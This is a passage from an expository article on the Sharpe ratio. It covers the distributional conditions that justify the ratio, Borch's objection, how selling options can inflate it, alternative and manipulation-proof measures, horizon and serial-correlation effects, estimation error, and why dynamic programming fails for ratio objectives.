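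This covers many distributions with fat tails or skew. *Sufficient conditions for expected utility to imply drawdown-based performance rankings* (Schuhmacher and Eling, 2011) lists the normal and extreme value distributions among those common in finance that qualify. *A Sharper Ratio* (Smetters and Zhang, 2013) gives the example of a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme returns much more often than the normal does.

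The same condition makes many rival measures redundant. The Sortino ratio, for example, divides the mean excess return by the downside deviation, which is the square root of the average squared shortfall below a target. With a target of zero excess return, a return of s(S + X) falls short only when X is below −S. The mean and the downside deviation are both proportional to s, so s cancels. Raising S then increases the numerator and reduces the denominator, so the Sortino ratio rises with the Sharpe ratio.

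In *A decision-theoretic foundation for reward-to-risk performance measures*, Schuhmacher and Eling (2012) proved this for many measures, including those based on value-at-risk (a loss that the fund exceeds only with some small probability). Their 2011 paper did the same for measures based on drawdown, the fall from a peak to a later low. They suggest that this may explain why different measures rank funds so similarly in studies. An analyst who chooses one of these measures over the Sharpe ratio is therefore implicitly assuming that the location-scale condition fails.

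An investor who builds a portfolio needs a stronger condition, because mixing assets can change the shape of the return distribution. Suppose two independent funds each return 3% or −1% with equal probability. Their return distributions have the same shape, but an equal mix of the funds returns 3%, 1% or −1%, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter.

Elliptical distributions solve this problem. Framstad (2026), in *Weighted selection from elliptical distributions*, credits the main results to Owen and Rabinovitch (1983) and Chamberlain (1983). A vector of elliptical returns is the vector of means plus a random shock that has been stretched by a fixed linear map. Before the stretch, the shock is equally likely to point in any direction, and its random length is independent of its direction. Every portfolio's return is then its mean plus a multiple of the same symmetric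 random variable, so all portfolio returns have distributions of the same shape. The normal and Student t distributions are both elliptical. *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) describes the elliptical family as the broadest for which the full mean-variance theory is known to hold.

Elliptical distributions are symmetrical, but many investments have skewed returns. In *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed*, Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer (2021) proved that the theory also allows some skewed returns. If there is a riskless asset, the mean and variance determine the distribution of every portfolio's return if and only if asset returns follow a specific skew-elliptical distribution. They tested this model on typical share portfolios and popular alternative investments and could not reject it.

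For example, suppose each asset's excess return is its mean multiplied by a skewed factor V, plus elliptical noise, where V averages 1 and is the same for every asset. A portfolio with mean M then returns MV plus noise, so its mean determines its exposure to V and, given that mean, its variance determines the amount of noise. If two portfolios have the same mean, the one with the higher Sharpe ratio has less noise, so every risk-averse investor prefers it.

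The theorem therefore refutes the claim that any skewness invalidates the ratio, but it does not justify using the ratio when skewness varies independently of the mean. Framstad shows that with q general sources of skewness, investors may need q + 2 funds, including the riskless one. Even with a single source, two investors may want different mixes of risky assets, and no single ratio can identify the best mix for both. Also, when tests fail to reject the model for typical portfolios, that is only weak evidence that it holds for a fund whose manager deliberately changes the shape of its returns.

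### Borch's objection

In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that ranking investments by mean and variance is absurd. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate the argument with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, with mean 10 and standard deviation 15. Ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal chances, with mean 20 and standard deviation 25. Everyone should prefer B, because it pays as much as A when it loses and more when it wins, but an investor who looks only at the means and standard deviations might be indifferent between them.

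Borch gave equations that produce such a pair for any two different combinations of mean and standard deviation. He concluded that no one could be indifferent between two such combinations. In 1974 he wrote that he would keep teaching mean-variance analysis but would warn students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

David Baron replied in 1977 that indifference between all assets with these two sets of figures implies quadratic utility. In the example, utility would have to peak at 35, so that payoffs of 25 and 45 lie equally far from the peak. If no available asset can pay more than 35, Borch's pair cannot arise, so the contradiction disappears.

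In 1969, Levy and Sarnat had already proposed a different remedy, discarding any asset that is plainly worse than another before comparing means and variances. The general test is first-order stochastic dominance. One asset dominates another if, for every sum, it is at least as likely to pay more than that sum, and more likely for at least one sum.

John Chipman and Baron offer the other defence, that neither ticket exists if all returns are normal. Borch's supporters could answer that a coin toss between two normal assets gives a return that is not normal. Chipman and Baron pointed out that a risk-averse investor would rather split the money between the two assets than toss a coin for them, and so can ignore such lotteries. Johnstone and Lindley are not fully satisfied, because a company's profits may depend on the outcome of a lawsuit, in which case its shares are already a lottery between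 two distributions.

They conclude that Borch went too far in saying that indifference curves cannot exist, but that no ranking by mean and standard deviation can consistently order every possible asset. His objection therefore rules out mean-variance analysis as a general theory of choice, but not its use on a restricted class of assets.

If the payoffs are excess gains, the Sharpe ratio ranks Borch's tickets correctly, with 0.67 for A and 0.80 for B. But Johnstone and Lindley note that his equations have a second solution, which produces a harder case. In this case, one asset pays 4 nine times in ten and −6 otherwise, and another pays 4 nine times in ten and 24 otherwise. The first has a mean and standard deviation of 3, and the second has a mean and standard deviation of 6. Both therefore have a ratio of 1, although the second can never lose.

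### Gains that lower the ratio

The ratio can even rank a better investment below a worse one. Suppose investment X pays −1 with probability 0.1 and +1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 0.8, its standard deviation is 0.6 and its ratio is 1.33. Investment Y pays the same, except that in a tenth of all cases it pays +11 instead of +1. Its mean is higher, at 1.8, but its standard deviation is 3.12, so its ratio is only 0.58. Y never pays less than X, yet an investor who maximised the ratio would choose X.

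Smetters and Zhang give an example from Stewart Hodges (1998) with more realistic figures. Two assets each have seven possible excess returns. The first six run from −25% to 25% in steps of ten points and have the same probabilities for both assets. The seventh, which has a probability of 1%, is 35% for one asset and 45% for the other. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.500 and 0.493 respectively, so the better asset ranks lower.

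In general, a small increase in an outcome lowers the ratio if that outcome is already more than 1/S standard deviations above the mean. The quadratic investor's utility peaks at the same point. The higher a fund's ratio, the closer this point is to the mean, so the problem is worst for the highest-ranked funds.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, measured the effect with an imaginary analyst who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the coming year, bought those and sold the others short. Using American shares from 1981 to 1999, they found that the typical average gain in an industry was about 64% a year, and the strategy never lost money. But the gains varied from year to year, so the ratio was only 4.26 even with money spread equally over all the industries, and about 2.5 for utilities alone. They estimated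 that ordinary share strategies often show hypothetical ratios of 1 to 3, so some have ratios close to those achieved with perfect foresight.

### Raising the ratio by selling options

If very good outcomes lower the ratio, a manager can raise it by selling call options. A call gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, so the seller collects a fee and gives up any gain above the strike. The manager can also sell put options, which give the buyer the right to sell at the strike, and so collect a fee for bearing the buyer's losses below it.

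Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the effect for a fund that holds a share index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, when the riskless rate is 5%. The fund sells options at Black–Scholes prices, so the sales require no skill and exploit no mispricing.

| Strategy over one year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.631 |
| Also sell 0.84 calls per unit of the index, with a strike 1% above today's price | 0.731 |
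| Instead sell 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below | 0.743 |
| Best possible with options at every strike | 0.748 |

A single option contract achieves 86% of the possible increase, and two achieve 96%. But if the index fell by 30% over the year, the fund with both puts and calls would lose about 75% of its value. Such a strategy makes steady, modest profits with rare, very large losses, and a short record may contain none of those losses.

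Goetzmann and colleagues cite press reports about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Its method appears to have included selling puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million with the fund.

Options can raise the ratio even if the index has normal returns. The highest ratio available is then the square root of exp(S²) − 1, where S is the ratio of the index. For the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2000, options could have raised the ratio from 0.450 to at most 0.474. For an index with a ratio of 1, the maximum would be 1.31. Location-scale and elliptical conditions on the underlying assets therefore do not guarantee that a ranking by the ratio is reliable if the managers can trade options on those assets.

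In 2007 the same four economists proposed a measure that managers could not inflate in this way. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, sets out their requirements. The measure must give each fund a single score that does not depend on the fund's size in money. A manager without special information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while an informed manager must be able to. The measure must also be consistent with the standard theory of market equilibrium. Their formula is

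Θ = [1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt)] × ln( (1/T) Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + r_fₜ)]^(1−ρ) )

where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, r_fₜ is the riskless return, T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years and ρ is a measure of risk aversion. The result is a yearly premium over the riskless rate, and it has the same value to the investor as the fund's actual record. Higher returns always raise the score, but large losses lower it by more than equal gains raise it. Each period also enters the sum separately, which removes the reward for changing risk in response to earlier results.

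Suppose the payoffs of X and Y are fund returns in units of 10%, and the riskless rate is zero. Over ten years, X returns 10% nine times and −10% once, while Y returns 10% eight times, −10% once and 110% once. With ρ equal to 3, X scores 7.1% a year and Y scores 10.7%, so Y, the better fund, now ranks higher.

The drawback is that someone has to choose ρ. Rácz reports that the original work used values between 2 and 4. One can also calculate the value at which the benchmark is the ideal holding for an investor without special information. For the index in the table above, that value is about 4.4.

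### Generalised ratios

Other researchers have looked for a ratio without the Sharpe ratio's faults. Cheridito and Kromer show in *Reward–risk ratios* that every ratio of reward to deviation can fall when returns improve, so changing the measure of spread is not enough. If the average absolute distance from the mean replaces the standard deviation, X still has a higher ratio than Y, 2.22 against 0.98. Cheridito and Kromer propose three families of ratios that never fall when returns improve and that also favour diversification.

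*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) defines the monotone Sharpe ratio as the highest ordinary Sharpe ratio an investor can reach by discarding part of the return. For Y, the best plan is to keep only 1.29 of the 11, which gives a monotone ratio of 1.35. Discarding money does not raise X's ratio, which stays at 1.33, so Y ranks first.

Finding the best amount to discard looks difficult, but Zhitlukhin proved that the monotone ratio S_m of an excess return D satisfies

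1 / (1 + S_m²) = min over c of E[max(0, 1 − cD)²]

which requires a search over only one number. *The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory* (2020) explains that the same measure comes from maximising a modified quadratic utility. The modified function stays flat after its peak instead of falling, which removes the defect of the original. *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (2019) shows that, for investments with a positive mean and some chance of loss, the monotone ratio equals a measure that Aleš Černý had proposed in 2003 for a different purpose.

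Hodges started from the exact case of exponential utility and normal returns, in which the best stake in a fund with Sharpe ratio S is worth S²/(2b). He defined a generalised ratio for any distribution as the square root of 2b times the value of the best stake to the exponential investor. This ratio equals the ordinary Sharpe ratio when returns are normal, and it does not depend on b for any distribution. It is 1.01 for X and 1.07 for Y.

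Hodges's ratio is exact only for investors with exponential utility, who would hold the same number of pounds in risky assets however rich they became. Smetters and Zhang proved that this kind of limitation is unavoidable if returns can have any distribution. No measure that depends only on the distribution can then rank funds correctly for every investor whose utility function belongs to a broad class that includes the exponential, quadratic and power functions.

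Their own ratio therefore requires knowing the investor's taste for risk, but not the investor's wealth. They write the condition for the best stake as an infinite series whose terms each multiply a derivative of the utility function by the average of a power of the excess return. They cut the series off after many terms and solve for the stake. The shortened equation can have many solutions, and they prove that, under a regularity condition, the real solution closest to zero converges to the right one. A fund could publish the ratio for a few standard levels of risk aversion, and a financial adviser could pick the one that suits each client.

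The theorem is also a reason to keep the ordinary ratio where it works, because any measure that works for all distributions must depend on investors' preferences. It is reasonable to rank funds by the Sharpe ratio when they hold similar assets and no options, and by a utility-based measure when their return distributions have clearly different shapes.

### Negative ratios

All the arguments for the ratio require a positive mean excess return. Suppose two funds both have a mean excess return of −2%, with standard deviations of 10% and 20%. Their ratios are −0.2 and −0.1, so the riskier fund ranks higher although its mean return is no higher.

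The expected-utility argument does not support this order. A risk-averse investor who can sell short should bet against a fund with a negative mean excess return, as Smetters and Zhang's analysis confirms. In the exact case the gain is still S²/(2b), so the fund with the ratio of −0.2 is more useful. An investor who cannot sell short should hold neither fund, and so gains nothing from either. Zhitlukhin's monotone ratio gives both funds the same value, since it is zero for any investment whose mean excess return is not positive.

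The ranking does have a literal meaning. An investor who had to accept a standard deviation of 10% would lose 2% on average with the first fund and 1% with half the money in the second. But investors can hold the riskless asset instead, which is better than either position.

Negative ratios are common in published tables because those tables use past returns. If a fund has a true yearly ratio of 0.40 and its returns are normal and independent from year to year, its average excess return over three years will be negative about one time in four. After a fall in the whole market, most funds in a table may have negative ratios, and their order is then little help in choosing which one to buy.

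## The ratio over longer horizons, from 1972

The argument for picking the fund with the highest ratio assumes a single period, but the definition of the ratio does not fix the period's length. A fund therefore has different ratios for its monthly, yearly and ten-year returns. Levy (1972), in *Portfolio Performance and the Investment Horizon*, showed that performance measures of this kind are systematically biased, even in a perfect market, if analysts measure returns over a different period from the one investors care about.

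### The square-root-of-time rule

The simplest conversion from one period to another treats a fund's excess return over several periods as the sum of its excess returns in each. Take q periods, each with mean m and standard deviation σ, and no correlation between them. The sum has a mean of qm. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so its variance is qσ² and its standard deviation is √q × σ. Its ratio is therefore

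S(q) = qm / (√q × σ) = √q × S(1)

A monthly ratio of 0.20 becomes 0.35 over a quarter and 0.69 over a year. Analysts use the rule to annualise ratios so that they can compare funds that report at different intervals. In *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, Sharpe multiplies the monthly ratio by √12. Gundersen explains in *The Sharpe Ratio* that the usual multiplier for daily returns is √252, because a year has 252 trading days. With exactly one year of daily returns, a fund's annualised ratio equals its t-statistic.

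The rule multiplies every fund's ratio by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the rule is inexact, because returns compound rather than add and many funds' returns are correlated from one period to the next. An investor with a ten-year horizon therefore may not be able to rely on a table of monthly ratios.

### Compounding

Suppose the riskless rate is zero and two funds have returns that are independent from year to year. Fund A has a mean return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%. Fund B has a mean return of 13% and a standard deviation of 30%.

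| Holding | One-year ratio | Ten years, square-root rule | Ten years, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 0.40 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Fund B | 0.43 | 1.37 | 0.71 |
| One third in B, reset every year | 0.43 | 1.37 | 1.12 |

By the Sharpe ratio, Fund B is better over one year and much worse over ten. A volatile fund that compounds for a decade has a small chance of an enormous gain, and the possibility of such a gain can lower the ratio. Gunthorpe and Levy (1994), in *Portfolio Composition and the Investment Horizon*, found that the best mix of assets in a portfolio also changes drastically with the holding period, even if returns are independent and their distribution never changes.

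The last row shows that trading can solve Fund B's problem. An investor who rebalances at the end of each year to keep a third of current wealth in B takes the same yearly risk as a holder of A and gets a higher ratio at both horizons.

For a fund that nobody rebalances, a longer horizon eventually lowers the ratio. Let the fund's expected value grow continuously at m a year above the riskless rate, with a constant volatility of σ, which is the standard deviation of its return per year. Its ratio over T years is

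(1 − exp(−mT)) / √(exp(σ²T) − 1)

The numerator can never exceed 1, while the denominator grows without limit. Lin and Chou (2003), in *The Pitfall of Using Sharpe Ratio*, use an equivalent formula to show that the ratio first rises and then falls. With m at 6% and σ at 15%, the ratio peaks at 0.94 after about 16 years and falls to 0.75 after 40 years, when the square-root rule would give 2.53.

### Serial correlation

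If a good month tends to follow a good month, monthly gains and losses reinforce each other and the yearly return varies more than the square-root rule implies. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out the correction. Let ρₖ be the correlation between returns k periods apart. The variance of the sum now includes a covariance for every pair of periods, and q − k of these pairs are k periods apart. The correct multiplier is therefore

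q / √( q + 2 Σ (q − k)ρₖ )

where the sum runs from k = 1 to q − 1. If every ρₖ is zero, this reduces to √q.

For a fund with a monthly ratio of 0.30, the square-root rule gives a yearly ratio of 1.04. If the correlation between monthly returns is 0.5 for neighbouring months and halves with each further month of separation, the correct figure is 0.64. If the correlations have the same sizes but alternate in sign, starting at −0.5, it is 1.71.

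Positive correlations as strong as those in this example are extreme for a share fund but not for a hedge fund. Hedge funds often hold assets that seldom trade, so their managers have to estimate monthly values. These estimates tend to lag behind the market, which spreads a single loss over several months. Lo found that serial correlation can cause the usual method to overstate a hedge fund's yearly ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for it can change the ranking of hedge funds dramatically.

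Kinlaw, Kritzman and Turkington (2015), in *The Divergence of High- and Low-Frequency Estimation*, compared Sharpe ratios at different horizons for hedge funds, mutual funds and "risk parity" strategies, which hold less of an asset the more volatile it is. *Sensitivity of Risk Adjustment to Measurement Interval*, CXO Advisory's summary of their work, reports that half of the hedge funds moved to a different tenth of the ranking when three-year returns replaced monthly ones. Some of this movement must be noise, because a fund's record contains few separate three-year periods. The risk parity result covers a longer record, from 1929 to 2010. Over that period, a risk parity mix of American shares and Treasury bonds had a higher ratio than a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds when returns were measured over less than 40 months, and a lower ratio when they were measured over more.

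Lin and Chou did a similar test on portfolios of small, medium-sized and large American companies, using yearly returns from 1927 to 2001. They simulated long holding periods in two ways. When they drew individual years at random, which removes any serial correlation, the ranking of the three portfolios was the same at every horizon from one to 25 years. When they drew blocks of consecutive years, large companies were best for horizons under four years and medium-sized companies were best for five years or more.

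They conclude that the horizon doesn't affect rankings when returns are independent. That was true of their three portfolios, but Funds A and B show that it isn't true in general. Their results for long horizons are also uncertain, since 75 years contain only seven separate ten-year periods.

### How precisely a record measures the ratio

Lo also derived the standard error of an estimated ratio. For independent, normally distributed returns, it is approximately

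√( (1 + S²/2) / T )

where S is the ratio per observation and T is the number of observations. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the mean, and S²/2 comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation.

Suppose a fund has a yearly ratio of 1, which is high, and an analyst has its monthly returns. The monthly ratio is 1/√12, or 0.29. After one year, the standard error of the monthly ratio is 0.295, and multiplying by √12 gives 1.02 for the yearly ratio. A range of two standard errors either side of an estimate of 1 runs from about −1 to 3, so the analyst can hardly tell an excellent fund from a bad one. After ten years, the standard error of the yearly ratio is 0.32 and the range runs from about 0.35 to 1.65. Narrowing the range to 0.2 either side of the estimate would take about a century of returns.

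Sampling returns more often than monthly does little to reduce the ratio's standard error. Over ten years, the standard error is 0.39 with yearly returns and 0.323 with monthly returns, so monthly data is worth using. Daily data only lowers it to 0.317, and no frequency can take it below 0.316, which is 1/√10. Frequent observations give a precise estimate of the standard deviation, but the average growth rate over ten years depends only on the first and last prices.

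*How Precision of the Sharpe Ratio Improves With Monthly Data* (Coleman, 2017) compares yearly and monthly estimates in detail and gives formulas for both short and long records. Approximations like Lo's are generally good with more than two years of monthly returns, so the figure of 1.02 for a single year is only a rough guide.

Real returns also depart from the formula's assumptions, because large price movements tend to cluster and extreme returns are more common than under a normal distribution. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a formula for the error that accounts for both effects.

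Sources differ somewhat on which interval to use. Chen and Lee (1981), in *The Sampling Relationship Between Sharpe's Performance Measure and its Risk Proxy*, found that estimated ratios tend to depend on a fund's risk, and recommended short intervals and large samples to reduce this bias. CXO Advisory suggests the longest feasible interval within the investor's horizon. The most sensible compromise is probably to estimate from short intervals and then apply Lo's multiplier, though this also requires estimating the correlations.

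A high ratio can mislead for reasons other than statistical error. Institutional Investor describes Janus Twenty, a mutual fund that lost 32% in 2000 and 29% in 2001 after its ratio had been three times the long-term ratio of the S&P 500. Sharpe told the magazine that his ratio can "give a false sense of precision".

### The highest ratio an investor can reach

So far the investor has held a fund until the horizon, or at most rebalanced once a year. An investor who can trade at any moment can reach a much higher ratio.

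The standard model has a riskless asset and a fund whose price moves continuously, with a constant mean excess return and volatility. The annual mean divided by the annual volatility is the instantaneous ratio, s. A fund with a mean excess return of 6% and a volatility of 15% has s = 0.40. The investor can trade continuously without costs and borrow any amount at the riskless rate. The highest total-return ratio at date T is then

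√( exp(s²T) − 1 )

| Horizon | Buy and hold | Square-root rule | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5 years | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 10 years | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.99 |
| 20 years | 0.93 | 1.79 | 4.85 |

The maximum follows from the prices of different outcomes. With continuous trading, an investor can construct a portfolio that pays one pound only if a particular market outcome occurs. Z is the price of that portfolio divided by the probability of the outcome, scaled to average 1 over all outcomes. It is high for outcomes in which the market does badly.

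Let D be the final gain from any strategy after repaying the stake with riskless interest. D costs nothing today, so the mean of ZD is zero. That mean equals the mean of D plus the covariance of Z and D, so the mean of D is minus the covariance. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in absolute value. The mean of D divided by its standard deviation therefore cannot exceed the standard deviation of Z, which in this model is √(exp(s²T) − 1).

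A strategy reaches the limit if its gain is a constant minus a multiple of Z. Z is never negative, so the gain cannot exceed that constant, but it has no lower bound because Z can be extremely large in a very bad market.

Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang (2007), in *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings*, give the trading rule that produces this gain. For a single risky fund, the amount to hold at any time is

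(s/σ) × (C − current wealth)

where C is the ceiling, which grows at the riskless rate. Suppose the riskless rate is zero, and an investor with £100 wants an average of £130 after ten years. The ceiling is then £137.60. At the start, the investor puts £100 in the fund. If wealth rises to £120, the holding falls to £47. If wealth drops to £80, the holding rises to £154, and the investor has to borrow £74 to pay for it.

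The trading strategy's final wealth has a standard deviation of £15. Putting £36.50 in the fund and leaving it there gives the same average, but a standard deviation of £33. The trading strategy loses money in 3% of cases, compared with 15% for buying and holding. But the buy-and-hold investor can't lose more than £36.50, while the trader loses more than that in about 0.7% of cases, and loses the whole £100 or more about once in 580. The option-selling strategies that raise a one-year ratio also carry a small chance of a large loss.

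Two features of the model make the maximum hard to reach in practice. Lenders must keep funding an investor who is losing money, even when the investor's wealth is negative. The investor must also stick to the original plan, even though re-optimising partway through would produce a different plan, a problem known as time inconsistency.

### Managers and investors with different horizons

Many investors plan for decades but hire managers whose bonuses depend on performance over a quarter or a year. Cvitanić and colleagues (2008) calculated how much an investor who wants the highest Sharpe ratio at a distant date loses from this mismatch.

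Their simplest example covers four quarters. In each quarter, a share price rises 10% with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls 10%. The riskless rate is zero, and the target is an average return of 2% a quarter. An investor who maximises the one-year ratio begins with 109% of wealth in shares, then moves to 79% after a rise or 147% after a fall. A manager whose ratio is measured every six months follows a similar pattern in the first two quarters, then starts afresh regardless of the earlier returns. The one-year ratio is 0.421 for the investor's plan and 0.403 for the manager's.

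A manager who maximises the Sharpe ratio for each quarter separately falls further short of the best possible ratio as the investor's horizon lengthens. One model has a share index with a mean return of 10% and a volatility of 20%, and a riskless rate of 3%. In this model, the best possible ratio doesn't depend on the average return that the investor wants, but the manager's ratio does.

| Investor's horizon | Best possible | Manager targeting 6% a year | Manager targeting 14% a year |
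|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 5 years | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 10 years | 1.55 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The losses are much larger if expected returns vary and tend to revert to an average. When the instantaneous ratio starts at 0.35, the best five-year ratio in the calibration is 0.80 and the quarterly manager's is only 0.06. Some of this gap probably arises because the model artificially requires the manager to aim for the same average return every quarter. If the reward for risk falls close to zero, the manager can meet that target only by taking an enormous stake.

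The trading rule may also help to explain a pattern in real funds. Keith Brown and colleagues reported in 1996 that American growth funds with poor results in the first half of a year tended to take more risk in the second half. They explained this as a tournament, in which managers who have fallen behind gamble to catch up because new money goes to the year's winners. Cvitanić and colleagues simulated 3,000 funds that had no rivals and maximised their one-year ratio. Among funds with below-median returns at mid-year, between 59% and 67% then increased their risk by more than the median fund, depending on the target return, compared with 55% in the 1996 study.

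The simulation shows that the pattern can arise without a tournament, but not which explanation is right, since both predict more risk after losses. The pattern is also disputed. One later study attributed it to a bias in how the 1996 paper measured volatility, and another did not find it in different data.

### When the short-period ratio is enough

The long-term investor's loss in these calculations depends on assuming that the investor wants the highest ratio at the final date. Robert Merton had studied a more conventional investor, who maximises the expected utility of final wealth, and in that case the horizon does not affect the optimal portfolio.

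Merton's investor has constant relative risk aversion, which means that the investor will risk the same fraction of wealth on a given gamble at any level of wealth. The utility function is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where W is final wealth and a higher γ means more aversion to risk. If γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth. The fund has the same constant mean and volatility as before.

If the investor always keeps a fraction f of wealth in the fund, final wealth is as good as a sure growth rate of

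r + fσs − γf²σ²/2

per year, where r is the riskless rate. This is highest when f = s/(γσ), and it then equals r + s²/(2γ). As in the one-period case, risk aversion affects only the size of the holding, and every such investor prefers the fund with the highest s. Neither the best fraction nor the choice of fund depends on T.

The Bellman recursion shows why a fixed fraction is the best policy of all. With a time τ left, the highest expected utility is

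[W^(1−γ)/(1−γ)] × exp( (1−γ)(r + s²/(2γ))τ )

The time left appears only in the second factor, which does not depend on wealth. The investor therefore faces the same problem at every moment and every level of wealth, choosing a portfolio for the next instant. Over an instant, only the mean and variance matter, so the best risky portfolio is the one with the highest instantaneous ratio. The recursion works because it passes expected utility from one stage to the next. The ratio only identifies the best portfolio within each stage.

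For an investor with γ = 4, the best policy is to keep two thirds of wealth in the fund with s = 0.40 and volatility of 15%, which is worth an extra two percentage points of sure growth a year. This policy has a ten-year ratio of 1.02, about half the maximum of 1.99. But the investor would refuse the strategy that reaches 1.99 because it could end with nothing, and for anyone with γ of 1 or more, no possible gain makes up for even a tiny chance of that.

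Cvitanić and colleagues note that as a manager's measurement period shrinks towards zero, the manager invests a constant fraction of wealth in the fund, exactly as in Merton's solution. With a target of six percentage points above the riskless rate, the manager is fully invested in the 6% fund and has a ten-year ratio of 0.90. This policy is ideal for an investor with γ = 2.67, so the shortfall from 1.99 is a loss only for someone who wants the ten-year ratio itself.

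Merton's result does need frequent trading. The economist Stanley Fischer distinguishes the investor's horizon from the holding period, the time between one trade and the next. In Merton's model the horizon can be any length because the holding period is almost zero. Like the buyer of Fund B, an investor who must lock money away for ten years, as in some private funds, cannot rely on the fund's short-period ratio.

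The result also requires constant investment opportunities. If a fall in share prices tends to raise future returns, shares are less risky over a long horizon than over a short one, and investors with γ above 1 generally hold more of them when their horizon is longer. The best holding then depends on the time left as well as on the current ratio. Only an investor with logarithmic utility can still ignore the horizon and choose the portfolio with the highest instantaneous ratio at every moment.

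## Why Bellman recursions fail for the ratio, from 1982

Merton's investor could plan backwards because the expected utility at each stage can be computed from the expected utility at the next. An investor who wants the highest Sharpe ratio over the whole run has no such recursion. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave formulas for the variance of a policy's total reward and a small example showing why they don't determine which policy to choose.

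Ma and colleagues distinguish two obstacles to dynamic programming, which fails for objectives that are fractions and for measures of risk such as the variance. Both obstacles apply to the Sharpe ratio, and removing one does not remove the other.

### Fractions do not add up

Choosing the option with the best ratio at one step may not give the best overall ratio, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a freelancer wants the highest average hourly pay over two jobs. The first job is already agreed and pays £100 for 10 hours. The second can be either a one-hour job for £30 or a 10-hour job for £200. The short job pays more per hour, £30 against £20, but the freelancer would then earn £130 in 11 hours, or £11.82 an hour. With the long job, the freelancer would earn £300 in 20 hours, or £15 an hour.

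If the first job had paid £100 for a single hour, the short job would have been the better choice. So the freelancer cannot choose the second job without knowing the first, which breaks the separability needed to solve the problem backward.

Dinkelbach's transform solves this problem for the freelancer by subtracting a charge for every hour worked. At £15 an hour, the short job is worth £15 and the long one £200 − £150 = £50, whatever happened before. These amounts add up across jobs, so a recursion can handle them, and the method for long-run rewards starts from the same step. But the transform relies on hours adding up, and standard deviations do not add up over stages. Variances do so only if the rewards at different stages are uncorrelated, and a decision maker who reacts to earlier results creates correlation.

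### The variance between branches

Let G be the total reward and X the outcome of the first stage. The law of total variance splits the variance of G into two parts:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | X)] + Var(E[G | X])

The first term is the average variance that remains once X is known. The second, the variance between branches, measures how far apart the expected totals are for different values of X. A recursion that passes back only the later variances would miss the second term.

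A two-stage example shows both problems. Stage 1 pays 0 or 4 with equal chances. In stage 2 the decision maker chooses between option A, which pays 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, and option B, which pays 1 or 5 with equal chances. Taken alone, A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its ratio is 2. B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so its ratio is 1.5.

The decision maker can react to the stage 1 result, which gives four plans. Each has four equally likely totals.

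| Plan | Possible totals | Mean | Average later variance | Variance between branches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5, 1.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.46 |
| Always B | 1, 5, 5, 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.77 |
| B after 0, A after 4 | 1, 5, 4.5, 5.5 | 4 | 2.125 | 1 | **2.26** |
| A after 0, B after 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 5, 9 | 4 | 2.125 | 9 | 1.20 |

For the best plan, the total variance is 2.125 + 1 = 3.125, so the standard deviation is 1.77 and the ratio is 4 / 1.77 = 2.26.

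The backward method would start with stage 2 and pick A, whose ratio of 2 is higher than B's 1.5, giving a total ratio of 1.46. Always choosing B gives a higher total ratio, 1.77. Stage 1 already has a standard deviation of 2, so choosing B instead of A raises the standard deviation of the total only from 2.06 to 2.83, while the mean rises from 3 to 5. Neither plan depends on the stage 1 result, so the variances of the two stages add, and the backward method fails only because the objective is a fraction.

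The two plans that react to stage 1 have the same mean and the same average later variance, but one has nearly twice the ratio of the other because its expected totals after the two stage 1 outcomes are closer together. Choosing B after a 0 and A after a 4 gives expected totals of 3 and 5, while the opposite choices give 1 and 7.

Stage 2 has the same options and probabilities whether the reward so far is 0 or 4. If the MDP's state records only the stage, a policy based only on the state must always choose A or always choose B, but the best plan depends on the reward so far.

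### Computing the ratio of a fixed policy

If the policy is fixed, its ratio is easy to compute. Write J(s) for the expected total reward from state s onwards and M(s) for the expected square of that total. Let r(s) be the reward that the policy earns in state s and p(s′ | s) the chance that it leads to state s′. The total from s is r(s) plus γ times the total from the next state, and squaring that sum gives Sobel's recursions:

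J(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) J(s′)

M(s) = r(s)² + 2γ r(s) Σ p(s′ | s) J(s′) + γ² Σ p(s′ | s) M(s′)

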